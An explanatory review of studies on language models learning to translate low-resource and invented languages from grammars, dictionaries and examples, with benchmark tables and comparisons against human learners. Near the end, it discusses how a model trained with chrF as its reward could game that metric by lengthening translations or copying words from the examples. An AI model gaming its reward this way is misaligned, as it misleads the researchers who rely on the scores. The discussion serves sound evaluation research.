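
*Aveu* becomes *dusémép*, which the dictionary in the prompt defines as "confession". The grammar excerpts supply the rest, scattered over several paragraphs:

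- Plural nouns take the article *nmév* (French *les*).
- The usual plural ending is *-v* (French *-s*).
- Nouns in *-dup* and *-mép* (French *-au* and *-eu*) take *-ri* (French *-x*) instead.
- Four of those nouns, including *xomép* ("tire"), are exceptions and take *-v* after all.

*Dusémép* ends in *-mép* and isn't one of the four exceptions, so the answer is *nmév dusémépri*. A model that applies only the general rule writes *dusémépv* and gets no credit. It can't copy the answer from the grammar, because *dusémép* doesn't appear there. Of the 240 words in the French dictionary, 191 don't appear in the grammar.

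### What GPT-4o-mini could do

The test covered 14 grammatical phenomena, ten from French and four from Latin, with 100 cases of each. The French cases ranged from "the corals" to "the gray tires that we chose", where the participle must agree with "tires". The model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 as a small model. Every prompt included dictionary entries for the words in the phrase. Some prompts added the translated examples from the relevant parts of the grammar, and others added those parts in full. A translation got full credit only if it matched the reference answer exactly, except that Latin words could come in any order. A French translation got half credit if its only error was an adjective on the wrong side of the noun.

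The table shows the percentage accuracy of translations into the new language when the prompt invited the model to reason first. The last column gives results for the same model after fine-tuning.

| Phenomenon | Dictionary | With examples | With grammar | With grammar, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural nouns | 0 | 15 | 66 | 98 |
| Plural masculine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 2.5 | 31 | 95 |
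| Plural feminine nouns with adjectives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 91 |
| Verb forms | 0 | 6 | 20 | 76 |
| Verb forms and plural nouns | 0 | 0 | 8 | 91 |
| Plural nouns and participle agreement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Latin subject, verb and object | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of all 14 | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 | 62.9 |

The zeros for the dictionary are expected, since its entries contain neither the article nor any endings. The prompts with examples are more informative, because they contain enough text for a good codebreaker to work on. A model that recognised the French behind the cipher would have scored far more than 1.8%. The researchers also tried a few cases on GPT-4o, o1-preview and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None broke the cipher, but the researchers caution that later models might.

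GPT-4o-mini could often apply a plural rule that it had only read, but the gap between 15% and 66% probably overstates how much the explanations helped. The grammar prints both *fmép* ("game") and *fmépri* ("games"), while a sample of the examples-only prompts has the plural without the singular. A model with the grammar could therefore have copied the change from *fmép* to *fmépri* without using the rule. Separately scoring the 26 nouns that the grammar mentions only in its explanations, mostly in lists of exceptions, would be a better test.

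GPT-4o-mini did only slightly worse on reversed French, getting 62% of plurals right compared with 70% for French in its normal order, even though a plural prefix is much less familiar than a plural ending. Translation into English was easier overall, with an average of 32.4% with the grammar, 22.8% with the examples and 2.4% with the dictionary alone. With the grammar, the model translated every simple plural correctly.

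### Training a model to use grammars

Marmonier and colleagues next fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 5,000 exercises in French-based languages, most with the reasoning written out. The exercises used many different keys and reworded versions of the grammar, so memorising one language would not help. Average accuracy rose from 9.5% to 62.9%.

That average combines different results for French and Latin. Accuracy rose from 13% to 88% on the ten French phenomena, but stayed below 1% on the four Latin ones, which the researchers had left out of the training. The training also lowered the Latin scores in translation into English, from about 10% to about 1%.

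In the Latin sentence *equus piratam timet*, "the horse fears the pirate", the final *-m* of *piratam* marks the pirate as the object, much as *=at* does in Kalamang. French nouns have no such marker. But Latin also requires the model to choose among several noun patterns and four verb patterns from long tables, while *=at* is nearly the same for every noun. The model may have failed because the rules were of a new kind or because there were too many of them, and the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, it had learned to apply French-like rules from a page, but not to use grammars in general.

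### Finding the right rule

These prompts made the task much easier because they contained exactly the right dictionary entries and only the relevant parts of the grammar. A reader with the whole book has to find a rule before applying it. *Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured these two steps separately for Zhuang, a language of southern China that the tested models could barely translate.

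The researchers took 109 rules from two Zhuang textbooks and matched each of 608 short phrases and sentences to the rule it depends on. One rule puts the adjective after the noun, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". The prompts gave the meaning of every word, so a rule couldn't help a model merely by teaching it vocabulary.

To test the finding step, the researchers gave each model a Zhuang phrase and asked which rules it needed. They did this with the whole list in one prompt, and again by asking about each of the 109 rules in turn. They also tried rules rewritten as computer code. The table shows how often, in per cent, the model picked the right rule:

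| Model | Whole list | One rule at a time | One at a time, as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.1 | 55.1 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.9 | 69.7 | 82.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.8 | 89.4 | 89.6 |

Although the list is only about 4,000 tokens long, a small fraction of Visser's grammar, the best model missed the right rule almost half the time. Asking the models about each rule separately worked much better, partly because they then picked more rules, typically about four instead of two. But this takes 109 questions for each phrase, and a full reference grammar would need many more.

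Zhang and colleagues also found that when they gave Qwen-2.5-72B the right rule, its translations quickly got worse as they added irrelevant ones. This may be one reason the explanations in the Kalamang book helped so little, since nearly all of them are irrelevant to any one sentence.

### Rules written as code

For the second step, the researchers gave the models the right rule and asked for a translation. The table shows the average BLEU score for the three models in both directions between Zhuang and Chinese:

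| Material added to the word list | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.5 |
| A random rule | 23.5 |
| The right rule | 45.7 |
| The right rule as code | 57.9 |
| Two examples of the rule | 60.2 |
| The right rule and two examples | 70.2 |
| The right rule as code and two examples | 72.4 |

The right rule added 20 points, while a random one slightly lowered the score, so the models were using what the rule stated. Two well-chosen examples helped more than the rule did, but adding the rule to them gained another 10 points, so the explanation was not redundant. Visser's book may contain enough examples to make up for missing explanations, whereas two examples leave some uncertainty about the rule.

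The rules were rewritten as code because grammar rules resemble short programs. Adding an ending is like addition, and choosing between two endings is like an if-else statement. GPT-4o turned each rule into a comment listing the steps and a function that imitates the translation. The tested models read this code as text and did not run it. Code raised the score by 12.2 points when the prompt gave the rule without examples, but by only 2.2 points when it included them. Some of the gain may come from GPT-4o's work rather than the code format, because GPT-4o, which is stronger than some of the tested models, had already interpreted the rules and put their steps in order. Giving the models the same steps in ordinary prose would have helped test this.

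Zhang and colleagues checked the result on Kalamang with Qwen-2.5-72B. They used paragraphs from Visser's grammar as the rules and the examples in those paragraphs as test sentences. The model also had a list of word meanings made for each sentence, so these scores are not comparable with those for the whole book. The right paragraph raised the score for translation into English from 34.6 to 39.2 chrF++, and code raised it to 40.7. The score for translation into Kalamang rose from 63.8 to 67.3 with the paragraph and to 67.0 with code. Random paragraphs made almost no difference.

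The Kalamang check suggests that Visser's explanations can help for reasons beyond the vocabulary they contain. The experiment with the divided book had left this question open. However, the prose around an example often describes that example, so it could give away part of the translation. Code made little difference on Kalamang, so its large advantage on Zhuang may not carry over to reference grammars.

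### Analysing the sentence

To apply a rule, a model also has to work out which words it applies to. The English sentence "the just judges pen firm drafts" contains the same six words as "the firm judges just pen drafts", and a dictionary can't show which of them is the verb. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026), the study of Xibe and Chintang by Pei and colleagues, tested what happens when the model doesn't have to work out the sentence structure itself. Its guided analyses come from treebanks, collections of sentences whose structure linguists have labelled word by word. A program works from the smallest phrases up to the whole sentence, and the model fills in the translations.

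The largest gain over a plain list of the same rules was 11.9 chrF, for Gemma 4 E4B on Chintang. That figure slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the list had lowered this model's score. Compared with the dictionary alone, the analysis added 6.7 points for Gemma 4 E4B and 13.7 for Qwen3-8B.

Training models to write the analyses helped much less than supplying them. On Chintang, Qwen3-8B scored 20.8 chrF with the list of rules and 31.2 with a supplied analysis. After fine-tuning on completed analyses, it wrote its own and scored 25.1. Fine-tuning on the translations alone gave 23.6, so learning to write analyses added only about 1.6 points. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the four trained models for translations close to the reference, which changed their chrF scores by less than 1.3 points in either direction.

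The fine-tuned models beat the supplied analyses in four of the eight comparisons across models and languages when scored by chrF, which measures overlap in letters. But the supplied analyses won all eight when scored by SBERT, which compares meanings. Fine-tuning probably taught the models to imitate the wording and length of the reference translations, which raises chrF even if the meaning is wrong.

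A model can have the right rule and still misapply it. The Xibe sentence *xan be gidame honggon hvlhambi* means "Cover ears while stealing a bell". A trained model correctly labelled *be* as an object marker and quoted the rule for it, but then translated *xan be* as "at the ear". It also took *gidame* to mean "pressing" instead of "closing" and made the ear the object of the wrong verb. Its final translation was "He is robbing small bells at the ear."

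Treebanks are rare for little-documented languages, so *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax* (2026) tested analyses by simple automatic parsers as well as by linguists, in five languages. The prompts had dictionary entries and a labelled sentence, but no grammar rules. For Chintang, GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 13.0 chrF++ unaided, 22.4 with the dictionary, and 30.7 with the dictionary and the linguists' analysis. With the parser's analysis instead of the linguists', it scored 27 to 28. The parser identified both a word's link and the type of link correctly only 57% of the time, yet its analysis gave about two thirds of the gain that the linguists' analysis did.

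With only the dictionary, GPT-5.6 Terra translated one of the Chintang sentences as "Please speak for a moment." With the analysis, it correctly wrote "They reportedly did not speak for a while." The labels supplied the negation, the subject and the fact that the speaker was reporting hearsay. The analysis worked better as a raw table of labels than as English sentences. The researchers suggest that models can follow a table more easily, but the table also included details of word forms that the sentences left out, and those details could explain the difference.

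### Where the process breaks

Even a correct analysis doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because the model still has to combine the parts. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the study by Pei and colleagues, got at least one phrase wrong in 82 of 151 Xibe sentences and 125 of 344 Chintang ones, even with the analysis provided. A second model scored the final translations from 0 to 100. Sentences with a phrase error averaged 54 for Xibe and 52 for Chintang, compared with 74 and 73 for the rest. Some of that difference may come from length, since long sentences have more phrases to get wrong and are harder to translate anyway.

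Accuracy also falls most steeply when models have to combine rules. In the Zhuang test, models did about half as well on rules requiring several operations as on simple ones. In the enciphered French, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 31% on masculine adjectives to 3% on feminine ones, although the grammar excerpts were equally long. The dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine, so the model has to form the feminine before it can form the plural. If that extra step had succeeded as often as the simple plural, accuracy would have fallen only to about 20%. The feminine rules may be unusually hard, or the model may tend to skip a step that the prompt doesn't ask for.

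The fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that combining skills is difficult in itself, because Marmonier and colleagues trained the model in stages. After six stages, the model had practised plural nouns with adjectives, where it scored 94% in the masculine, and participle agreement with plain nouns. It scored 9% on phrases that needed both, and a seventh stage with exactly those phrases raised this to 82%. Some of the skill does carry over, since earlier in the training the model scored 38% on a different combination that it had not yet practised.

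Errors in finding and applying rules compound when a sentence needs several rules. Suppose a model finds the right rule half the time, as Qwen-2.5-72B did with the Zhuang list, and applies it correctly 66% of the time, as GPT-4o-mini did with plurals. If errors are independent, a sentence that needs three rules comes out entirely right about 4% of the time (0.33³). Finding rules 89% of the time would raise this to 20%, while applying them correctly 98% of the time would raise it only to 12%. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different models and languages. It also ignores the extra difficulty of combining rules, so the true rates could be lower.

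When the prompt contains a whole book, the largest obstacle is therefore probably finding the right rule. When it contains only the relevant rules, as in the Xibe and Chintang study, the main difficulty is working out which words they apply to. Even when the prompt also shows which words each rule applies to, models still struggle to combine the rules. But nearly all of this evidence comes from small or older models. In the test by Petty and colleagues, GPT-5 translated 97% of sentences exactly with the smallest invented grammar, far more than GPT-4o-mini managed with enciphered French. No one seems to have tested a leading 2026 model on the enciphered grammars or the Zhuang rules, and such a model might find and combine rules much more reliably.

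## How do the models compare with people given the same book?

### The learner of Kalamang

When Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, it claimed that the model learns to translate into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content", as quoted in Slator's trade-press article *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*. According to Shaw and colleagues, that person was a linguist who did the task for Tanzer's team and scored 57.0 chrF translating into Kalamang, compared with Gemini's 59.1.

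The comparison includes only one human learner. The margin of error on a 50-sentence test, about three points either way, accounts for the choice of sentences but not for differences between learners. Aycock and colleagues also object that the learner may have kept learning during the test. Gemini had the study material in its context for every sentence but no memory of earlier test sentences, while a person would remember some of the words and endings they had already looked up. This would have raised the human score, so if the objection is right, Gemini would lead a learner without that advantage by more than two points.

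Google's team also asked the learner to rate translations, including the learner's own. Aycock and colleagues point out that this could bias the ratings, since the learner wasn't fluent in Kalamang. A learner who has misunderstood a rule may mark a correct translation as wrong and overlook errors in their own translations that come from the same misunderstanding.

The two scores also don't show how close either translator came to a fluent speaker's level. A fluent speaker wouldn't score 100, because two good translations of a sentence rarely match letter for letter. Without a speaker's score on the same sentences, we can't tell whether 57 is close to the practical maximum or well below it.

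### The Kanuri experiment

Shaw's team ran a more careful comparison in 2025 with Kanuri, using John Hutchison's 373-page grammar from 1981. They scanned the book, converted the scan to text with software and corrected the errors by hand. The text came to more than 300,000 tokens, and the team extracted 2,001 translated examples from it for separate use. They also had a 1990 Kanuri dictionary that Hutchison co-wrote.

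The test sentences came from the team's dictionary-based and humanitarian sets. A typical sentence from the dictionary-based set is advice to wear protective gear when using a long grass cutter. The prompts included the dictionary or glossary terms, so a model didn't have to guess the technical vocabulary.

GPT-4.1 translated about 100 sentences from each set into Kanuri twice, once with the dictionary and the whole grammar in the prompt and once with the dictionary and only the extracted examples. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of the dictionary-based sentences using the dictionary and the whole grammar. For each sentence, the linguist broke the English into grammatical units, looked up the words, found the relevant grammar sections through the table of contents, and applied the endings and word order those sections described.

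The table gives the results with margins of one standard deviation. Human judges scored fluency and accuracy, and a score of 100 would mean that they found the translations as good as a native speaker's.

| Sentences | Translator and material | chrF | chrF++ | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | GPT-4.1, none | 13.6 ± 0.9 | 10.4 ± 0.7 | – | – |
| Dictionary | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 17.7 ± 0.4 | 13.7 ± 0.3 | 8.7 ± 4.0 | 21.2 ± 6.0 |
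| Dictionary | GPT-4.1, examples only | 19.2 ± 0.5 | 15.0 ± 0.4 | 15.4 ± 5.2 | 28.8 ± 6.9 |
| Dictionary | Linguist, whole grammar | 19.3 ± 0.4 | 16.0 ± 0.4 | 11.5 ± 4.6 | 26.9 ± 6.7 |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, none | 16.0 ± 0.4 | 12.2 ± 0.3 | – | – |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, whole grammar | 23.4 ± 0.7 | 18.4 ± 0.6 | 6.9 ± 3.6 | 35.3 ± 7.5 |
| Humanitarian | GPT-4.1, examples only | 24.3 ± 0.6 | 19.5 ± 0.6 | 8.8 ± 4.0 | 35.3 ± 7.5 |

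The linguist's score and GPT-4.1's best result were both about 19 chrF on the dictionary-based sentences. Shaw and colleagues conclude that a leading model translates about as well as a skilled person with the same references. But GPT-4.1 scored its 19.2 with only the examples in the prompt, while the linguist worked from the whole book. With the whole book, GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points lower than the linguist on chrF and 2.3 lower on chrF++. Both gaps are well outside the stated margins, so the linguist made somewhat better use of the same book.

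On humanitarian sentences, the model did no better with the whole grammar than with the examples alone. Shaw's team had expected the grammar to help most with these sentences, because the book's text shares less vocabulary with them. The model also scored higher on the humanitarian set than on the dictionary set. The team suggests this is because many glossary entries were whole phrases, which gave the model some ready-made structure.

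### How native speakers judged the translations

Three native speakers of Kanuri wrote the reference translations and later judged fluency. They chose between a native speaker's translation and one by the model or the linguist, without knowing which was which. They didn't see the English original, so they couldn't easily judge whether the meaning was right. Two speakers rated each pair, and neither had written the reference translation in it.

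The team measured accuracy by back-translation. Native speakers translated both Kanuri versions back into English, working only on sentences they hadn't translated originally. A native English speaker who had no part in designing the study then chose the result closer in meaning to the original. An awkward but correct Kanuri sentence should translate back into normal English, so this method largely separates meaning from style.

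If two translators are equally good, each should win half of the comparisons. The team therefore doubled the percentage of wins, so that equally good translators would score 100. Suppose a model matches the native speaker on 30% of sentences and is clearly worse on the rest. The judges will choose at random on the matched sentences and prefer the model's version for half of them, or 15% of all sentences. Doubling that gives a score of 30, the percentage of sentences on which the model matched the native speaker.

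The team also allowed for small samples by treating every win rate as equally likely beforehand, which has the effect of adding one win for each side. With *k* wins in *n* comparisons, the score is

200 × (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The published accuracy scores imply that the judge preferred the linguist's version to the native speaker's in 13 of 102 cases. GPT-4.1's version won in 14 cases with the examples and 10 with the whole grammar. The 5.8-point gap between the linguist and the model with the same book therefore reflects a difference of only three sentences, far too few to rank them. The fluency scores imply even fewer wins, an average of five for the linguist and seven for the model with examples.

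These scores measure preference, and a translation can lose to a native speaker's and still be usable. The round trip also changed the meaning of native translations. For example, a toad came back as a salamander in the native version and as a frog in the model's. A sentence about tobacco flowers that women use to colour their teeth came back from the linguist's translation as one about bitter tomatoes, yet the judge preferred it to the native version, which mentioned only "some flowers". But many of the model's losses were clear failures. In one, a warning to stay away from people who shout in public came back as advice about investigating where meetings take place.

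Both the model and the linguist did better on accuracy than on fluency. They could often convey some of the meaning of a sentence but rarely wrote Kanuri that a speaker would find natural.

### Why the Kanuri scores are so low

The study material raised GPT-4.1's score by about 41 chrF points on Kalamang, but by only 6 and 8 points on the two Kanuri sets. Part of the gap is due to harder Kanuri sentences, since the model did better on simple ones from a Kanuri textbook. However, Hutchison wrote both the textbook and the grammar, so the textbook's wording may be unusually close to the grammar's examples.

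Even the Kanuri textbook sentences scored 24 points below Kalamang. The languages and their books differ, and only the Kalamang prompt contained sentence pairs from the same collection as the test. The Kanuri reference translations also followed the dictionary less closely. Shaw's team told the native speakers to put naturalness first and to drop a supplied word if it didn't fit, for example because it belonged to another dialect. The speakers sometimes disagreed about the most natural wording. A model that used the dictionary word could therefore lose points for a translation that a reader would understand.

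Easy test sentences can make both the model and the human learner look far more capable than they are. From the Kalamang scores of 57 and 59, a reader could conclude that a book is enough to produce a fairly good translator. With more realistic sentences, the linguist and the model again scored about the same, but native speakers rarely preferred either one's translations.

### Two tests that people won

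In *Hire a Linguist!* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a person did clearly better than a language model. The paper's system, LingoLLM, splits each word of a sentence into parts, looks the parts up in a dictionary and gives a language model the results with a grammar or a summary of one. One of the researchers, who had no prior knowledge of Manchu, did the same job by hand for 35 sentences in two hours and scored 20.3 BLEU, compared with 9.1 for LingoLLM. A model given only three example translations scored 0.8.

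The large gap was measured in a small test. The person was also on the team that had produced the English reference translations, so shared habits of wording may have raised their BLEU score. LingoLLM ran on GPT-4 and the smaller Mixtral, both from 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an invented language, Camlang, which rules out prior knowledge of its words. Linguistics students at Cambridge and Oxford designed it by combining features of real languages, such as the vowel harmony of Turkish and the changing initial consonants of Welsh. Its grammar has about 9,500 tokens and its dictionary has 1,511 entries. The test had 47 everyday questions in Camlang, such as what a child needs to do to survive, and each question had six possible answers.

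A reader can't answer these questions just by looking up the words. For example, *lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". It has seven parts, and sound changes alter every one of them, so none appears in its dictionary form. The reader has to undo these changes before looking up the parts.

One first-year linguistics student at Oxford took the test with the grammar and dictionary, and the models had the full text of both in their prompts. The researchers also checked the written explanations for correct answers. The strict score counts a correct answer only if its explanation analysed the sentence and gave the meaning of the question and options correctly and completely. The lenient score allows gaps in the explanation but no errors in meaning. All figures are percentages.

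| | Camlang | Same questions in English | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 16.7 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 89.4 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.4 | 85.1 | 0 | 4.3 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 97.9 | 0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 95.7 | 0 | 29.8 |
| Student | 87.2 | 91.5 | 55.3 | 68.1 |

The student got 41 questions right and GPT-5 got 22, although GPT-5 did slightly better in English. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly matched individual words to the dictionary and guessed the rest from common sense. The strict scores exaggerate the difference, because GPT-5 gave an incomplete account of the options in 20 of its 22 correct answers and would have failed the strict test on those even if it had understood the options. The lenient scores are fairer, and the student's is still more than twice GPT-5's.

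The student took about 11 minutes per question, while GPT-5 took under two. Giving the models search tools instead of the full text lowered their scores, with o3's falling to 27.7%. The researchers suggest that searching for a word as it appears in the sentence often finds nothing, because the dictionary lists only its basic form.

Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary, and models have improved since. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on new problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from examples. Members of the official jury marked the answers by the same rules they use for people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored high enough for a gold medal, and prior knowledge of some of the languages gave models no significant advantage. A model that can do this might well close much of the gap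 on Camlang, although working out a rule from a short puzzle differs from finding one in a book. No one seems to have repeated the Camlang test with a 2026 model.

### Translating with a book and knowing a language

All of these people, including the linguist in the Kanuri study, were beginners who had the book open. A model that matches them performs at the level of a careful novice who looks things up, which is well short of what a speaker can do.

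Translation is also a poor guide to a model's other language skills, even in languages it handles well. *M-GATE* (2026) tested 53 models on translation and on detecting grammatical errors, and found a moderate correlation of 0.56 between the two. OpenAI's GPT-5 models were among the best translators but did poorly at judging grammar. The best model at that task, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Kalamang study, too, Gemini 1.5 Flash had trouble telling correct sentences from scrambled ones.

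The comparisons with people use only written sentences, so they don't show whether the model or the person could follow a conversation, reply in time or transcribe a recording. A grammar describes the sounds of a language, but reading about a sound is very different from recognising it in fast speech.

### Do people use explanations better than models do?

Aycock and colleagues tentatively suggest that models and people learn to translate in different ways, though they didn't test any people. They cite education research that finds people learn to solve problems more efficiently from worked examples with explanations than by discovering the method for themselves. Gemini, by contrast, did best with sentence pairs alone.

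Shaw and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and blame the grammar itself. If the explanations were useful and models merely failed to understand them, a linguist should have got much more out of the book than GPT-4.1 did, but the linguist did no better than the model with examples. They also argue that an ideal reader would probably translate worse with a grammar and dictionary than with parallel sentences alone. This can't be right if the grammar contains the same sentences, as Hutchison's does, because an ideal reader would ignore anything that didn't help.

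The results suggest that people may use a whole grammar better than models do. GPT-4.1 had a lower chrF score with the whole grammar than with the examples alone, while the linguist worked from the whole grammar and matched the model's better score. The linguist could use the table of contents to find the relevant sections, and models have often failed to choose the right rule from a long list. But the linguist never worked from the examples alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing to the linguist's score.

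People also did better than the models on Manchu and Camlang, and Liu and colleagues attribute the student's success to systematic use of the rules. Here, too, the person had both rules and examples, and nobody tested the person with only one of them. The linguist and the student also had training in linguistics, which makes a reference grammar much easier to use. A reader without that training might rely on the examples as heavily as Gemini did.

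To settle the question, researchers would need to repeat the divided-book experiment with people. One group would learn an invented language from the explanations, another would learn it from the examples, and a third would use both. A model would also work from each version. If adding the explanations helped people much more than it helped the model, that would support Aycock's view.

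## Is the ability to learn from a book itself a product of training?

A model's weights don't change while it uses a grammar book, but earlier training may have taught it how to use one. If so, the model learned in training how to work from reference material in general, and it gets the specifics, such as the words and endings of Kalamang, from the book in its context. Šnajdr and colleagues call this general skill a "meta-skill" and argue that developers can train it directly.

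If the ability to learn from a book is a product of training, a model that practises translating some languages with reference material in its prompt should also get better at translating others, but only when it has material for them. A gain that remained without the material would have to come from stored knowledge or something simpler, such as neater answers. If practice helped only with very similar languages or prompts, training would be producing narrow habits instead of a general skill. There was some sign of this with the enciphered languages, where practice with French rules didn't help with Latin ones.

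### Eleven languages for practice, seven for testing

In June 2026, Šnajdr's team trained two small models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 11 languages and tested them on seven others as well.

| Use | Languages | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Four varieties of Romansh, into German | 13,892 |
| Training | Choguita Rarámuri (Mexico), Gyeli (Cameroon), Japhug (China), Kagayanen (Philippines), Tuatschin (Switzerland), Ulwa (Papua New Guinea), Vamale (New Caledonia), to and from English | 9,695 |
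| Test only | Sursilvan and Surmiran, two more varieties of Romansh, into German | 0 |
| Test only | Kalamang, to and from English; Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, from English | 0 |

The Romansh varieties kept for testing are hardly new, since Tuatschin is a dialect of Sursilvan. The paper describes the last five languages as unrelated to the training languages, but it lists Wolof in the same family as Gyeli, and Kachin in the same family as Japhug. Both families are so large that the languages in each pair are only distantly related.

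Each prompt starts with a short profile of the language and the sentence to translate. It then gives the retrieved dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages, and ends with a request to reason step by step. Most of the languages with published grammars lacked usable dictionaries, so OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote entries for them. No speaker of the languages checked those entries. Kalamang had its real word list. For Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, the paper lists dictionaries and sentence pairs but no grammar.

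### Rewarding the better answers

The team compared two ways of training on the same prompts. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the reference translation more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the training program rewards the better ones.

For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, each with its reasoning and a final translation. The reward was the chrF score of the translation, divided by 100 to give a number from 0 to 1. An answer with no readable translation got zero. The program then compared each reward r with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the eight:

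advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose two answers score 0.20, four score 0.30 and two score 0.40. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0 and +1.4. The program makes the two best answers more likely and the two worst less likely, in small steps that keep the model close to its original version. Because answers are compared within the group, the model can still learn from a hard sentence on which every translation is poor, as long as some are better than others. The reward does not score the reasoning or the use of the dictionary, so if the model learns to use the material, it does so because that tends to produce better translations.

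### Better on new languages, but only with the material

The table shows average chrF scores for Qwen3-4B on the paper's 0-to-1 scale, where 0.01 equals one point on the usual 0-to-100 scale.

| Test languages | Material in the prompt | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romansh varieties used in training | Yes | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Romansh varieties used in training | No | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
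| Other Romansh varieties | Yes | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Other Romansh varieties | No | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| The five other languages | Yes | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| The five other languages | No | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked better for Romansh, but much of that ability was in the weights, since the model still scored 0.46 with no material in the prompt. Reinforcement learning did much better on the five other languages, but only with material in the prompt. Adding the material raised the untrained model's score by about 5 points and the reinforcement-learned model's by about 15, as we would expect if the ability to learn from a book is itself a product of training. Scores on Kalamang, Dinka and Guarani, which have no relatives among the training languages, rose 7 to 10 points with the training, about the same as on Wolof and Kachin.

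The failure of supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Its average score of 0.09 combines a gain on Kalamang, from 0.26 to 0.29, with a collapse on the other four languages. On Kachin it scored 0.01, which is less than an unrelated sentence in the same alphabet would usually get. The model was probably failing to produce any translation on many of these prompts, and nobody has explained why. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026), a theoretical study of simplified transformers, showed that training a model to use examples of one task can weaken its use of examples for others, which may be part of the reason. The comparison also favoured reinforcement learning because the model trained that way could practise reasoning from the material, while the fine-tuned model practised only the finished translations.

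### What the model learned to use

To find out whether practice with the material mattered, the researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning without any. These are the scores for translation into Kalamang:

| Training | Material at test time | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.26 |
| Without material | Yes | 0.28 |
| With material | No | 0.17 |
| With material | Yes | 0.35 |

Training without the material raised the score by about 2 points, and training with it added another 7. This is the study's best evidence that the skill can be trained, because the two trained models had the same reward and test prompts. Some of the skill existed before training, since the untrained model scored 0.26 with the material and 0.15 without it.

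The team then removed one kind of material at a time from both training and testing. Drops in score are given in points on the usual chrF scale.

| Removed | Loss into Kalamang | Loss from Kalamang | Loss on two Romansh varieties used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 8.4 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Sentence pairs | 7.3 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| Grammar passages | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The model had learned to use a dictionary and similar sentences. The test had only 100 Kalamang sentences in each direction, so a loss of 1.5 points could be chance. There is little sign that the model learned to use a grammar, but it may not have had much opportunity. The program picks grammar passages by shared letters, so many of them were probably irrelevant to the sentence. Sentence pairs mattered much less for Romansh, perhaps because the model's weights already encoded how Romansh sentences are built.

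### Doubts about the gain

Part of the improvement could come from better formatting, since an unreadable answer scores zero and a model without instruction training may often produce one. Llama did have instruction training, and its score on the five languages rose from 0.14 to 0.24 with the material and from 0.07 to 0.12 without it. Nearly half of its gain may therefore be unrelated to using the material. For Qwen, training without the material rewarded readable answers just as much, but produced a gain of only 2 points on Kalamang.

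"Unseen" here means absent from the team's own training. Four of the five languages have some presence online, so the models may have processed text in them during pretraining. When Hus and Anastasopoulos gave GPT-4-turbo no material, it scored 29.4 chrF++ translating into Guarani, compared with 5.1 into Kalamang. Qwen3-4B is far smaller and could do little in any of the five languages without help, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the training may have helped the model combine what little it knew with the prompt. The Kachin result is also weaker because a native speaker found the FLORES+ translations in Kachin (also called Jinghpaw) mostly wrong, and the test sentences here come from an earlier version of that collection.

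A more serious problem is that chrF was both the reward and the measure of success. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this metric interference. In one of their experiments, a model wrote 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence, and a program chose among them using COMET, a neural network that scores translations. The average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, while chrF fell from 43.2 to 39.8. Choosing by chrF instead raised chrF by only 0.2 points, so the distortion isn't always large. But reinforcement learning changes the model over many steps, which gives it more chances to exploit the measure. The model might learn to write longer translations, because chrF gives recall more weight than precision, or to copy likely-looking Kalamang words from the examples. Like the ability to learn from a book, copying would raise the score only when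 the prompt contained reference material. Šnajdr and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human evaluation. A few dozen judgements by speakers of Wolof or Guarani would help show whether the translations really improved.

The models are also very small. Even after the full training, Qwen3-4B scored far lower at translating into Kalamang than GPT-4.1, which had the book and sentence pairs but no special training for the task. The Manchu experiment showed that larger models use such material better. The June 2026 result shows that practice can strengthen a weak skill, but not how much a leading model would gain from the same practice, since its developer may already have trained it on many tasks with documents.

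### Training on other kinds of document

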